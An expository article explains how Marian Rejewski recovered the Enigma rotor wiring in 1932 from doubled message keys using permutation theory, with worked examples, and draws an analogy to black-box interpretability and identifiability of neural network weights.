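# Recovering hidden wiring from inputs and outputs: Rejewski's Enigma attack and black-box interpretability

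## The question, the Enigma machine and the terms needed

Investigators can observe only the inputs and outputs of some devices. When is that enough to work out the hidden mechanism? In one well-documented case, Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, recovered the internal wiring of the German army's Enigma cipher machine in the last weeks of 1932 without ever having handled the army model. He used intercepted radio messages, algebra and two months of daily settings that French intelligence had obtained from a German spy.

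Researchers now ask much the same about neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to look inside these networks, points out that people design the training but do not decide what a network learns from it. Anyone outside the company that runs the network usually sees only questions and answers.

### The Enigma of 1932

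The German army put Enigma I, its standard model, into service on 1 June 1930, according to *Cryptographic design flaws of early Enigma* (Ostwald, 2023). The machine had a keyboard of 26 letters and, behind it, 26 small lamps, one under each letter of the alphabet. When the operator pressed a key, a lamp lit up, and the letter above it went into the message.

*An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (Rejewski, 1980) describes the parts between the machine's keys and its lamps. The plugboard at the front had six cables that each swapped two letters, so twelve letters changed places and the other fourteen passed straight through. The plugboard led to a fixed entry disc, which in the army machine passed the letters on in alphabetical order, and then to three rotors on a common axle. A rotor is a disc with 26 contacts on each face and 26 wires inside that connect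 one face to the other in an irregular order. The reflector, at the far left, had contacts on one face only, joined in pairs by 13 wires.

Pressing a key turned the right-hand rotor by one place, a twenty-sixth of a revolution. According to Crypto Museum's *Enigma explained*, the key closed the circuit only after the rotor had turned. Current then ran through the plugboard, leftwards through the three rotors, into the reflector, back through the rotors by a different route, through the plugboard again and to a lamp.

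Crypto Museum's *Enigma wiring* gives the wiring of rotors I, II and III and the pre-war reflector A, which is enough to follow a key press by hand. The example below uses a real plugboard setting from the French material, printed in Carter's *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* (2005), which pairs A–P, B–L, C–Z, F–H, J–K and Q–U. The rotors are in the order I, II, III from left to right, with A, A and Z showing in their windows. Pressing A turns the right-hand rotor from Z to A, and the current takes the path in the second column. The third column shows the path after a second press of A, which turns the right-hand rotor to B.

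| Part the current reaches | First press of A | Second press of A |
|---|---|---|
| Plugboard | A → P | A → P |
| Right-hand rotor (III) | P → E | P → H |
| Middle rotor (II) | E → S | H → U |
| Left-hand rotor (I) | S → S | U → A |
| Reflector A | S → T | A → E |
| Left-hand rotor, backwards | T → L | E → A |
| Middle rotor, backwards | L → K | A → A |
| Right-hand rotor, backwards | K → U | A → Z |
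| Plugboard | U → Q | Z → C |
| Lamp | Q | C |

The rotors stepped so that the same key would give different letters, as it did here with Q and then C. If the rotors had never moved, the machine would have replaced each letter with the same substitute throughout, and a codebreaker could have attacked the message by counting letters, since the most common one would probably stand for the most common letter in German. Because the right-hand rotor moved with every keypress, each letter of a message was enciphered with a new alphabet. According to *Facts and myths of Enigma*, this made letter frequencies in the enciphered text almost perfectly even, so counting failed. The middle rotor advanced about once for each full turn of the right-hand one, and the left-hand rotor moved more slowly still. Usually, then, only the right-hand rotor moved over six consecutive letters, and Rejewski's algebra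 depends on this.

Pressing Q instead of A at the first position sends the current through the wires of the second column in the opposite direction, from bottom to top, and lights lamp A. Enciphering is therefore its own inverse, so the receiving operator sets up an identical machine, types the enciphered text and reads the message off the lamps. Willi Korn, the engineer who applied for a patent on the reflector in 1926, wanted to remove the switch between enciphering and deciphering. He also believed that a second pass through the rotors would scramble the text further. Ostwald calls this a fatal miscalculation, because the three rotors still had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions, each producing a single alphabet, no matter how complicated the current's path was.

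The reflector also weakened the cipher by preventing the machine from ever enciphering a letter to itself. For that to happen, the current would have to return along the wires it came in by, but the reflector always sends it back from a different contact. A single rotor can still connect a letter to itself, as rotor I does with S in the table. *The Enigma*, an introductory text hosted by the University of Mainz, formally proves that the whole machine cannot, even with a plugboard that does not swap letters in pairs.

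Every army machine had the same wiring in its rotors and reflector, and that wiring stayed fixed for years; the Germans did not replace the reflector until November 1937. The order of the three rotors, with six possibilities, changed only once a quarter until February 1936. The plugboard connections, the rotors' basic position, and the letter rings (movable rims that shifted the visible letters against the wiring) were set from a key list and changed daily. The message key, three letters that the operator chose as the rotor starting position, changed with every message. To tell the receiving operator the key, he set the rotors to the day's basic position, typed the three letters twice, and put the resulting six letters at the head of the message, and Rejewski exploited this doubled message key.

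Ostwald puts the number of possible settings in this period at about 6.9 × 10¹⁸. That figure assumes the attacker already knows the wiring, which the Poles did not. The 26 wires of a single rotor can be arranged in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶. However, these numbers are a poor guide to difficulty. The plugboard contributed by far the largest factor to the number of settings, with 100,391,791,500 arrangements, yet Ostwald rates it a weak component because its effect stayed the same throughout a message and codebreakers found ways around it. The important difference in 1932 was that the Poles had to find the wiring only once but the settings every day.

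### Permutations in a four-letter alphabet

A permutation is a rule that sends each letter of an alphabet to a letter and never sends two letters to the same one. The plugboard, each rotor and the reflector act as permutations of 26 letters. Four letters, a to d, are enough to show how the algebra works.

The notation (a b c d) means the permutation that sends a to b, b to c, c to d, and d back to a. A closed loop like this is called a cycle. A cycle of two letters, such as (a b), swaps them and is called a transposition. A cycle of one letter, such as (c), leaves that letter unchanged. Every permutation splits into cycles that share no letters.

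Rejewski reads products from left to right, so XY means X first and then Y. Many textbooks use the opposite order. For example, let P = (a b c d) and T = (a b). Then PT sends a to b and back to a, b to c, c to d, and d to a and then to b, so PT = (a)(b c d). The order matters, because doing T first gives a different permutation, TP = (a c d)(b).

The inverse X⁻¹ undoes X. The inverse of (a b c d) is (a d c b), and a transposition is its own inverse. Undoing a product means undoing its last step first, so (XY)⁻¹ = Y⁻¹X⁻¹.

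Conjugation by T turns a permutation H into T⁻¹HT. Its cycles are the cycles of H with each letter replaced by the one T sends it to, so it can be written down without multiplying the permutations. For example, if H = (a b c)(d) and T = (a b c d), then T sends a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, so T⁻¹HT = (b c d)(a). This works because, if H sends x to y, then T⁻¹HT sends the replacement for x to the replacement for y. T⁻¹ takes the replacement for x back to x, H takes x to y, and T takes y to its replacement. Since conjugation only relabels letters, the cycle lengths don't change.

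Rejewski needed the converse, which is also true. If two permutations have the same cycle lengths, some T turns one into the other, and often several do. In the example, one can write the cycle (b c d) under (a b c) in three ways, as b c d, c d b or d b c, and each pairing gives a different T. An equation of this kind therefore narrows the possibilities for T but may not determine it.

Turning a rotor is an example of conjugation. Let a toy rotor with four contacts have the wiring N = (a b d c), and let P = (a b c d) again be the shift by one place. After the rotor turns one step, the current enters at the contact one place further on, follows the wire there, and comes out one place back. The same wires therefore produce a new alphabet, PNP⁻¹ = (a c b d).

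Rejewski writes S for the plugboard, N, M and L for the right, middle and left rotors, and R for the reflector. Ignoring the rotors' turning, the machine is the product SNMLRL⁻¹M⁻¹N⁻¹S⁻¹. Everything after R undoes what came before it, so the machine is a conjugate of the reflector. The reflector consists of 13 transpositions, and conjugation preserves cycle lengths. Rejewski could therefore know from the machine's design alone that every alphabet Enigma can produce also consists of 13 transpositions, whatever the wiring or rotor positions. Both effects of the reflector follow, because these transpositions are their own inverses and leave none of the 26 letters in place.

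### Networks, queries and symmetries

A neural network also has a plan, called its architecture, which specifies its parts and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and together with the architecture they determine everything the network computes. The parts are usually arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many different weighted sums of them, and passes a new list to the next layer. Between the sums, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, or bend, such as the ReLU function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a bend, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer can. A single unit, or neuron, might compute max(0, 2x − 6), which is zero until the input x reaches 3 and then rises by 2 each time x increases by 1.

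A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for each token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which combine layers of the kind just described with attention. Attention lets the computation at one token use information from other tokens. Barez and colleagues note that the original transformer used ReLU, while the more recent Llama 3 uses a different function. A method that relies on ReLU's sharp corner at zero therefore does not automatically work on Llama 3.

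Black-box access means being able to see a system's inputs and outputs but nothing inside it, whereas a white-box method reads the weights or the internal activity. A query, or probe, is an input that the investigator chooses, together with the output the system returns. Someone testing a chatbot can ask it anything, as often as the budget allows. Rejewski had less than black-box access, because he could not type on a German machine and saw only the enciphered side of whatever German operators sent.

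Even unlimited queries cannot determine every internal detail. For example, a network that computes 5 × max(0, 2x − 6) and one that computes 10 × max(0, x − 3) have different weights but give the same output for every x. A change to the internal parts that leaves every output the same is a symmetry, and no query can detect it. Enigma has symmetries too. As long as the left-hand rotor stands still, one could rewire its left face by any permutation T, so that L becomes LT, and rewire the reflector to match, so that R becomes T⁻¹RT. The two changes cancel, and the same lamps light. Once the left-hand rotor turns, most rewirings of this kind do alter the output, so observing the machine while that rotor moves can reveal more about the wiring.

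A property of a system is identifiable if the system's input-output behaviour determines it. Weights are usually called identifiable if that behaviour determines them up to the symmetries. Extraction means recovering a network's weights, or an exactly equivalent set, from queries.

Recovering a model's weights can be mistaken for understanding what they do. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of a model's internal activity, and of the operations on it, that produces a particular behaviour. Describing a mechanism therefore means saying which internal parts do what and how they produce the behaviour together. For Enigma, recovering the wiring left little to explain, because engineers had designed each part for a purpose and Rejewski knew those purposes. The same is true of the lone neuron above, whose weights make it easy to see that it responds to inputs over 3. But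 a company that trains a large language model has all its weights and may still be unable to say how the model arrives at a given answer. Single neurons in such models often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so even a complete list of the weights does not show what each part does.

Behaviour alone does not determine the mechanism. For example, one program might add whole numbers below 100 digit by digit, carrying where needed, while another looks up each answer in a table of 10,000 entries. Both give the same answer to every query, so an investigator needs some information about the architecture to tell which one is running. Rejewski had that information from the start, from German manuals and a commercial Enigma that the Cipher Bureau had bought.

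## 1932: From doubled message keys to six known permutations

In the autumn of 1932 the Cipher Bureau told Rejewski to work on the army's Enigma, which his predecessors had given up on. Rejewski recalls in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* that he received the commercial machine and, each day, dozens of intercepted messages. He began with the first six letters of each message, the doubled message key, so he did not yet need to know how the army's model differed from the commercial one.

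### Why operators enciphered the key twice

The message key gave each message its own rotor starting position. Without it, every message of the day would have started from the same position, so one alphabet would have enciphered all the first letters, another all the second letters, and so on. A codebreaker with enough messages could then have solved each alphabet by counting letters, as Rejewski and his colleagues did with a Swiss machine of the Enigma type in 1940. The Germans thought the message key itself needed enciphering, and they had it sent twice because radio reception was often poor.

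Rijmenants (2010), in *Enigma Message Procedures Used by the Heer, Luftwaffe and Kriegsmarine*, gives the example of the key GHK, which becomes XMCFZQ when the operator types it twice from the day's basic position. The receiver types XMCFZQ from the same position and reads GHKGHK. If the two halves differ, he knows the radio link has garbled a letter.

The German army used this procedure until 15 September 1938. For six letters of each message, the procedure brought back the weakness that the message key was meant to remove. Since every operator enciphered his doubled key from the same basic position, one permutation enciphered the first letter of every doubled key that day, another enciphered the second, and so on up to the sixth. Rejewski called these six permutations A through F. At the outset he knew neither the permutations nor the message keys.

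The doubling is visible in the intercepts. *The Enigma* prints an illustrative list of 65 message openings from one day, in which every message that begins with z has y as its fourth letter. Likewise, every message with u as its second letter has m as its fifth, and every message with w as its third letter has p as its sixth.

### One step from each message

Suppose a message begins dmq vbn and the unknown first letter of its key is x. The operator typed x at the first position, where A turned it into d, and again at the fourth, where D turned it into v. Because every Enigma alphabet swaps letters in pairs, A also turns d back into x. Doing A and then D therefore takes d to x and then to v, so we know that the product AD sends d to v without knowing x. By the same argument, the second and fifth letters show that BE sends m to b, and the third and sixth show that CF sends q to n.

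Rejewski's other two examples, which he admits are somewhat artificial, are von puy and puc fmq. They show that AD sends v to p and p to f, so the three messages together give d, v, p, f as a fragment of a cycle. They also give o, u, m, b as a fragment of BE and c, q, n, y as a fragment of CF. Rejewski went on adding letters until he came back to the one he had started with, closed the bracket, and began a new cycle with an unused letter. For this day he obtained the following cycles, shown here without spaces between the letters:

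AD = (a)(s)(bc)(rw)(dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)

BE = (d)(k)(axt)(cgy)(blfqveoum)(hjpswizrn)

CF = (abviktjgfcqny)(duzrehlxwpsmo)

He called these three permutations the characteristic of the day, because their form usually changed from one day to the next.

Each message supplies one step of each product, so a codebreaker needs enough messages for every letter to appear in each of the first three places. If operators chose keys at random, 80 messages would leave on average about one of the 26 letters missing from each place. A single missing step can be filled in, since only one letter is left for the missing one to go to. Rejewski, writing from memory, put the number needed at approximately 80 in his 1980 paper and at around 60 in the later memoir. Borowiak and Grajek explain in *Enigma History and an Unexpected Treasure Trove* that he kept no records of his former work while living in communist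 Poland, but that a technical report he had written in 1940 later turned up in London and broadly confirmed his story. Repeated keys add nothing to a characteristic, so the number of different openings matters more than the number of messages. The 65 openings in *The Enigma* include only 40 different ones, and those are enough to fix all three products for this day.

### Why the cycles come in pairs

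Every cycle in the characteristic has a partner of the same length. AD, for example, has two cycles of ten letters, two of two and two of one. Rejewski explained this with a theorem about permutations that swap every letter with another, called pairings here. If X and Y are pairings of the same alphabet, then XY contains an even number of cycles of each length.

The proof starts with any letter a₁. Let a₂ be its partner in X, a₃ the partner of a₂ in Y, a₄ the partner of a₃ in X, and so on, alternating between X and Y. The alphabet is finite, so the chain must eventually repeat a letter. The first repeated letter must be a₁, because the chain has already used both partners of every other letter. The chain must return to a₁ through Y, because the partner of a₁ in X is a₂. It therefore has an even number of letters, a₁ to a₂ₖ.

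X takes a₁ to a₂ and Y takes a₂ to a₃, so XY takes a₁ to a₃, a₃ to a₅, and so on back to a₁, forming a cycle of k letters. X also takes a₂ₖ to a₂ₖ₋₁ and Y takes a₂ₖ₋₁ to a₂ₖ₋₂, so XY runs through the even-numbered letters in the opposite direction, forming a second cycle of k letters. Each chain therefore produces two cycles of equal length, and any remaining letters belong to other chains. If X and Y share a swap, its two letters form a chain that produces two one-letter cycles.

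In *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*, Casselman (2009) works through an eight-letter example with X = (a h)(g f)(c b)(e d) and Y = (a d)(b f)(e c)(g h). Applying X and Y alternately, starting from a, gives the chain a, h, g, f, b, c, e, d. The product XY is (a g b e)(h d c f), where the first cycle contains the letters in odd positions in the chain and the second contains those in even positions, in reverse order.

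Casselman says the result is not deep. In an afterword to Rejewski's memoir, the mathematician Cipher Deavours wanted teachers to introduce it as "the theorem that won World War II".

The theorem can also help fill in an incomplete characteristic. Suppose two letters have not yet appeared in first place, so that there are two ways to complete AD. The two versions differ by a single swap, which either joins two cycles or splits one, so one version has one more cycle than the other. Since the cycles come in pairs, only the version with an even number of cycles can be right.

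### From a product back to its factors

Rejewski had AD and wanted A and D separately. The chain in the proof also shows how to find them. The two letters of any swap lie in different cycles of the same length, and as one letter moves forwards through its cycle, its partner moves backwards through the other. The codebreaker therefore writes out one cycle and puts the other underneath in reverse order. The vertical pairs are the swaps of A. To find the swaps of D, he pairs each lower letter with the upper letter one place to its right, and the last lower letter with the first upper letter. In Casselman's example, a g b e over h f c d gives the vertical pairs ah, gf, bc and ed, which are the swaps of X, and the diagonal pairs hg, fb, ce and da, which are the swaps of Y.

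However, the lower cycle can start at any of its letters. Shifting it by one place gives two different pairings with the same product. *Representing Random Permutations as the Product of Two Involutions* (2015) proves that two cycles of n letters have exactly n factorings of this kind. A single cycle of n letters also splits, again in n ways, into two permutations that are each their own inverse. But in every such split, at least one of the two permutations leaves some letter unchanged, which Enigma's reflector prevents.

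On this day no cycle length occurs more than twice, so it is clear which cycles belong together. AD has 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 possible factorings, BE has 9 × 3 × 1 = 27 and CF has 13. Once A, B and C are known, D, E and F follow, so there are 20 × 27 × 13 = 7,020 combinations, in line with Rejewski's general figure of several thousand to several tens of thousands. Before the characteristic was known, A alone could have been any of the 7,905,853,580,625 ways to arrange 26 letters in 13 pairs.

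### How lazy keys settled the rest

Rejewski chose among the 7,020 combinations by supposing that many operators would pick keys such as aaa or bbb, a hypothesis he later said had luckily proved true. He wrote that a cryptologist generally doesn't know such preferences beforehand and has to make up for it with long tests, imagination and sometimes an ounce of luck.

If anyone had used aaa that day, its enciphered form had to begin with s, because a and s are the two one-letter cycles of AD and can only be swapped with each other. Rejewski considered three openings that begin with s: sug smf, sjm spo and syx scw. The second letter of an enciphered aaa must come from the cycle (c g y), the partner of (a x t). This rules out sug smf and sjm spo, since u and j belong to nine-letter cycles. Only syx scw passes, because y is in (c g y) and the third letter, x, is in the thirteen-letter cycle that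 does not contain a. A random opening would pass all these tests about one time in 450. According to *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring*, syx scw also occurred five times that day, as one would expect of a popular key.

If syx scw is the encryption of the message key aaa typed twice, then C swaps a with x, which is enough to factor CF completely. The second cycle of CF, written in reverse order, is o m s p w x l h e r z u d. When this row is placed under the first cycle with x below a, each letter is below its partner in C. Shifting the row one place to the right gives the partners in F.

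| First cycle of CF | a | b | v | i | k | t | j | g | f | c | q | n | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner in C | x | l | h | e | r | z | u | d | o | m | s | p | w |
| Partner in F | w | x | l | h | e | r | z | u | d | o | m | s | p |

The sixth letter of syx scw is w, and F does swap a with w, but this adds no evidence for the guess. CF sends x to w, so F must swap a with w in any factoring where C swaps a with x.

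The same guess also aligns the three-letter cycles of BE, because it makes B swap a with y. This leaves 180 of the 7,020 combinations, since there are still 20 possibilities for AD and nine for the long cycles of BE. The third letter of every message key is now readable, along with a few first and second letters, and these guide the next guesses. The opening sjm spo occurred three times and reads as a?c. Taking it to be abc makes B swap b with j, which settles BE and leaves 20 combinations. *The Enigma* instead uses auq amn, which reads as s?s. Taking that to be sss makes B swap s with u, which gives the same alignment of the nine-letter cycles. If one guess had been wrong, the two would have agreed only about one time in nine.

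The short cycles of AD come next. The opening rjl wpx, which occurred four times, reads as ?bb. If it is bbb, then A swaps b with r, which halves the number of combinations to ten. Another repeated opening, wtm rao, reads as ?cc, and assuming it is ccc gives the same alignment. The opening ldr hde reads as ?kk. If it is kkk, then A swaps k with l, which fixes the alignment of the ten-letter cycles and leaves one combination.

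| Permutation | Its 13 swaps |
|---|---|
| A | as br cw di ev fh gn jo kl my pt qx uz |
| B | ay bj ct dk ei fn gx hl mp ow qr su vz |
| C | ax bl cm dg ei fo hv ju kr np qs tz wy |
| D | as bw cr dj ep ft gq hk iv lx mo nz uy |
| E | ac bp dk ez fh gt io jl ms nq rv uw xy |
| F | aw bx co df ek gu hi jz lv mq ns py rt |

Any of these guesses could have been wrong. In his 1980 paper Rejewski illustrates the method on the same characteristic with a different, hypothetical guess, that xqr gve stands for jjj, which would make nfa qqb ppp and eug imf zzz. This guess and aaa are equally consistent with the characteristic, so the codebreaker needs the rest of the day's traffic to choose between them. *Rejewski's method for recovering the Enigma message password* (2006), a note for a university cryptography course, describes the work as trial and error, in which the codebreaker follows a guess until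 it leads to a contradiction, then backs up and tries another.

The traffic leaves little doubt about the six permutations in the table. They turn all 40 different openings in *The Enigma* into keys that a bored operator might choose. Eighteen of these keys are one letter repeated three times, a pattern found in only 1 in 676 random keys. The others are runs on the keyboard, such as qwe and rfv, or runs in the alphabet, such as abc and uvw.

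The Germans later forbade keys of three identical letters. The operators then began to avoid repeating any letter, and Rejewski found that this habit also revealed the keys. About 11 per cent of random three-letter keys contain a repeated letter. If a wrong combination turned the day's keys into random letters, 80 different keys would all lack repeats only about once in 14,000 times. By this rough calculation, fewer than one of the 7,020 combinations would pass by accident, on average.

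### Procedure, reflector and habit

According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Polish Attack on Enigma II*, the repeated key gave Rejewski the products, and the operators' bad habits let him separate them into factors. The reflector contributed by far the most, by making that separation feasible. Without it, A would generally not be its own inverse, and the openings would have revealed A⁻¹D instead of AD. Any of the 26! permutations could then have been A, each with its own matching D, whereas the reflector left 20 candidates.

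The characteristic depended on the shared basic position as well as on the doubling. From September 1938 army operators chose a new basic position for each message, so the openings no longer came from the same six alphabets and the characteristics disappeared, even though operators kept enciphering the key twice until 1940. If operators had chosen their keys at random instead of by habit, the openings would have fitted all 7,020 combinations equally well. Rejewski thought the Germans would have done better not to encipher the message keys at all, since enciphering them failed to hide them and also gave him six successive permutations.

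Rejewski did not choose the letters that went into the machine. Someone able to type on it at the basic position could have read A off the lamps, one swap for each key pressed. Rejewski knew only that the first and fourth inputs were the same letter, as were the second and fifth and the third and sixth, and he had to guess some of these letters from the habits he expected of the operators. He did not need to know the rotor order, the plugboard setting or the basic position. Nor did it matter whether the middle rotor moved during the six letters, because the reflector makes every Enigma alphabet a pairing wherever the rotors stand. The rotor equations he used next do require the middle rotor to stand still.

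He could now read every message key of the day but none of the messages. From a key such as abc, he knew which letters the operator had set in the rotor windows before typing the text, but he needed the wiring to work out the alphabets that followed from that setting.

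## 1932–1933: From six permutations to the rotor wiring

Once Rejewski had the permutations A to F for a day, he used what he knew of the machine's construction to write six equations, with the known permutations on the left and the unknown wiring on the right. The current passes through the same parts in the same order for all six letters, and on most days only the right-hand rotor moves from one keypress to the next.

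### Six equations that share one rotor

As before, S stands for the plugboard, N, M and L for the right, middle and left rotors, and R for the reflector. Rejewski added P, the permutation that sends each letter to the next one: a to b, b to c, and finally z to a. After the right-hand rotor has turned k places, its wires act as PᵏNP⁻ᵏ, as in the toy rotor with four contacts. The rotor turns before the current flows, so it stands one place past the basic position for the first letter and six places past it for the sixth:

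A = S · PNP⁻¹ · MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ · PN⁻¹P⁻¹ · S⁻¹

B = S · P²NP⁻² · MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ · P²N⁻¹P⁻² · S⁻¹

and so on, up to F with P⁶ and P⁻⁶.

The block in the middle, MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹, is the same every time, so Rejewski replaced it with a single letter, Q. Q acts like a reflector that combines the real one with the two slower rotors. Because Q is a conjugate of R, it consists of 13 swaps. The first equation becomes A = SPNP⁻¹QPN⁻¹P⁻¹S⁻¹, which has three unknown permutations (S, N and Q) instead of five.

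This works only if the middle rotor does not move between the first letter and the sixth. The right-hand rotor advances the middle one at one particular step in each full turn. Six letters have five steps between them, so the equations fail for five of the 26 starting positions and hold for the other 21. *Permutation Groups and the Solution of German Enigma Cipher* (Tuma, 2003) gives 20 days out of 26 because it also excludes days when the middle rotor moves just before the first letter. The equations still hold on those days, because Q stays the same for all six letters.

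Rejewski exploited the repetition in the doubled message key, and these equations contain a second repetition. The same wiring N appears in all six, each time turned by a known amount. If every keypress had used a new rotor, every equation would have added a new unknown. The designers made the rotor turn to vary the alphabet, but this also gave an attacker six equations involving the same wiring.

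### Removing the plugboard and the other rotors

The French material contained the plugboard connections for each day in September and October 1932. With S known, Rejewski could move it to the left of each equation. He moved the outer powers of P across as well and gave the results new names:

U = P⁻¹S⁻¹ASP = NP⁻¹QPN⁻¹

V = P⁻²S⁻¹BSP² = NP⁻²QP²N⁻¹

and likewise W, X, Y and Z from C, D, E and F. Now everything on the left was known, and only N and Q remained on the right.

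The unknowns are still hard to separate, because U to Z all consist of 13 swaps and therefore all have the same cycle lengths. Given two permutations of this kind, there are 2¹³ × 13! = 51,011,754,393,600 ways to turn one into the other by conjugation. Rejewski therefore multiplied neighbouring equations to get permutations with longer cycles. In the product UV, the N⁻¹ at the end of U cancels the N at the start of V, which leaves

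UV = NP⁻¹(QP⁻¹QP)PN⁻¹

VW = NP⁻²(QP⁻¹QP)P²N⁻¹

The bracket is the same in both lines, and also in WX, XY and YZ. The only difference between one line and the next is an additional P⁻¹ before the bracket and an additional P after it. Let H = NPN⁻¹. Conjugating UV by H supplies exactly that difference:

VW = H⁻¹(UV)H

The same H turns VW into WX, WX into XY, and XY into YZ. Q, which contained everything Rejewski did not know about the reflector and the other two rotors, has dropped out, leaving him with four equations and one unknown, H.

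Conjugation preserves cycle lengths, so all five products must have the same cycle lengths. Rejewski notes that if they differ, either the calculation contains an error or the middle rotor moved.

### A worked example

*The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* next uses the six permutations from the previous section and the plugboard S, which swaps a–p, b–l, c–z, f–h, j–k and q–u. U comes from relabelling the letters of A, first by S and then by P, which moves each letter one place along the alphabet. For example, A swaps a with s. S turns a into p and leaves s alone, and P then moves p to q and s to t, so U swaps q with t. V, W and X come from B, C and D in the same way, but with shifts of two, three and four places.

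| Permutation | Its 13 swaps |
|---|---|
| U | ax bu ck dr ej fw gi ho lp ms nz qt vy |
| V | ar bv co dh ex fl gk iz jp mn qy su tw |
| W | as bz cp dq eo fw gj hl iy kr mu nt vx |
| X | ap bf cu dv ei gr ho jn ky lx mz qs tw |

Multiplying neighbours gives

UV = (aepftybsnikod)(rhcgzmuvqwljx)

VW = (akjcevzydlwnu)(smtfhqibxopgr)

WX = (aqvloikgnwbmc)(puzftjryehxds)

Each product has two cycles of 13 letters, as the test requires. (In its final alignment the source misprints the last letter of UV's second cycle as y. It must be x, since y is already in the first cycle.)

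To solve VW = H⁻¹(UV)H, one writes the cycles of VW under those of UV. The first cycle of UV can go with either cycle of VW, and each cycle of VW can start at any of its 13 letters, so there are 2 × 13 × 13 = 338 candidates for H. The equation WX = H⁻¹(VW)H also allows 338 candidates, and the true H must be in both lists.

Rejewski called the full comparison rather tedious and said he shortened it with various tricks, which he didn't describe. One shortcut is to guess only where H sends the letter a. Suppose it sends a to k. The first equation then places the cycle of UV that starts aepf… above the cycle of VW read from k, which is kjce…, so H sends k to n. The second equation places the cycle of VW that starts akjc… above the cycle of WX read from k, which is kgnw…, so H sends k to g. H cannot send k to both n and g, so the guess is wrong.

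The guess that H sends a to y gives these rows:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cycle of UV | a e p f t y b s n i k o d |
| Its image in VW | y d l w n u a k j c e v z |
| Cycle of VW | a k j c e v z y d l w n u |
| Its image in WX | y e h x d s p u z f t j r |

Besides a, five letters occur in both the first row and the third: e, y, n, k and d. The two alignments send each of them to the same letter, for example k to e in both cases. The third row also supplies j → h, which aligns the second cycle of UV, and all 26 values then follow:

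H = (ayuricxqmgovskedzplfwtnjhb)

No other permutation satisfies both equations. H is also a single cycle of 26 letters, as any conjugate of P must be.

Rejewski called the last two equations superfluous, but they are a useful check. Computing Y and Z from E and F shows that this H also turns WX into XY and XY into YZ. This supports the earlier guesses about lazy message keys, because a wrong factoring of the characteristic would almost certainly have failed the check.

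It remains to get N out of H = NPN⁻¹. Rearranged, this means that N relabels the cycle of H as the cycle of P, which is the alphabet in order. So one writes the alphabet under the cycle of H and reads off N in vertical pairs: a → a, y → b, u → c, r → d, and so on. Sorted by the upper letter, the wiring is

| | |
|---|---|
| Right-hand face | a b c d e f g h i j k l m |
| Left-hand face | a z f p o t j y e x n s i |
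| Right-hand face, continued | n o p q r s t u v w x y z |
| Left-hand face, continued | w k r h d m v c l u g b q |

This wiring does not match the army's rotor I, II or III in any position, so the example shows how the method works, not what Rejewski found in 1932.

### Twenty-six equivalent answers

The alphabet can begin at any of 26 places under H, not only under the letter a, and each gives a different N. If N is one solution, the others are NP, NP² and so on up to NP²⁵. Rejewski says that, physically, choosing another solution only turns one face of the rotor relative to the other.

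This is a symmetry in the sense defined earlier. If one replaces N with NPᵏ and Q with P⁻ᵏQPᵏ, the additional powers of P cancel in all six equations, and the machine lights the same lamps. No quantity of doubled message keys from such days could therefore tell the 26 versions apart. (Neural networks have symmetries as well, though of other kinds.)

Movement of the middle rotor doesn't settle the matter either. If the right-hand face of the middle rotor is rotated to match the left-hand face of its neighbour, the two changes cancel however the rotors turn, because rotating a face and turning a rotor are both powers of P and can be done in either order. Changing the rotor order does settle it, because a rotor must have the same wiring in every slot, and when it moves, the part that cancelled its rotation is no longer beside it. Rejewski left the choice open until he had all the rotors.

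### The entry disc and the stolen keys

The equations above leave out the fixed entry disc, and Rejewski had to know the order of its contacts. When a rotor turns one place, the current enters it at the neighbouring contact, and P describes this correctly only if neighbouring contacts belong to neighbouring letters of the alphabet.

The contacts on the commercial Enigma's entry disc followed the order of the keyboard, which began q, w, e, r, t, z. The army machine had the same keyboard, so Rejewski assumed that it had the same entry disc. Under that assumption, the products UV, VW and the rest had different cycle lengths. He suspected that the middle rotor had moved and repeated the work with material from other days, but the result was always the same. The Cipher Bureau again considered giving up on Enigma. The Poles lost a great deal of time because the assumption about the entry disc was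 wrong.

In December 1932, or perhaps early in 1933, Rejewski guessed that the contacts on the entry disc followed the alphabet. His first test succeeded, and he recalled that the rotor wiring "began flowing from my pencil". Dillwyn Knox, a British codebreaker working on Enigma, had not thought of this. When Polish, French and British codebreakers met near Warsaw in July 1939, his first question was about the entry disc. According to his niece, he was furious to learn how simple the answer was.

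Rejewski's guess was lucky but informed. Of the 26! possible orders, he tried only two, both tidy enough that an engineer might have picked them. He adds that a way to deduce the order was found later.

Rejewski took the plugboard settings from photographed tables of daily keys that reached the Poles in December 1932. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, had obtained the tables from the German spy Hans-Thilo Schmidt. To find N, Rejewski needed only the plugboard connections. The rotor orders and positions in the tables became useful when he put the whole machine together.

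### The other rotors and the reflector

The two months of stolen keys, September and October, happened to fall on either side of a quarterly change in the rotor order, so a different rotor was on the right in each month. Rejewski could therefore use the same method twice and obtain the wiring of two of the three rotors. Lawrence (2004), in *The Versatility of Rejewski's Method*, uses the method to solve for the second rotor.

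Rejewski says only that the third rotor and the reflector presented no great difficulties by then. The likely reason is algebraic. Once N is known, so is Q for any day with a known plugboard. If the middle rotor M is also known, one can remove it from Q to get LRL⁻¹, where L is the left-hand rotor in that day's position. Because L's position differs between days, collecting several days gives equations of the kind Rejewski had just solved, with one unknown rotor in several shifted positions in front of an unknown reflector.

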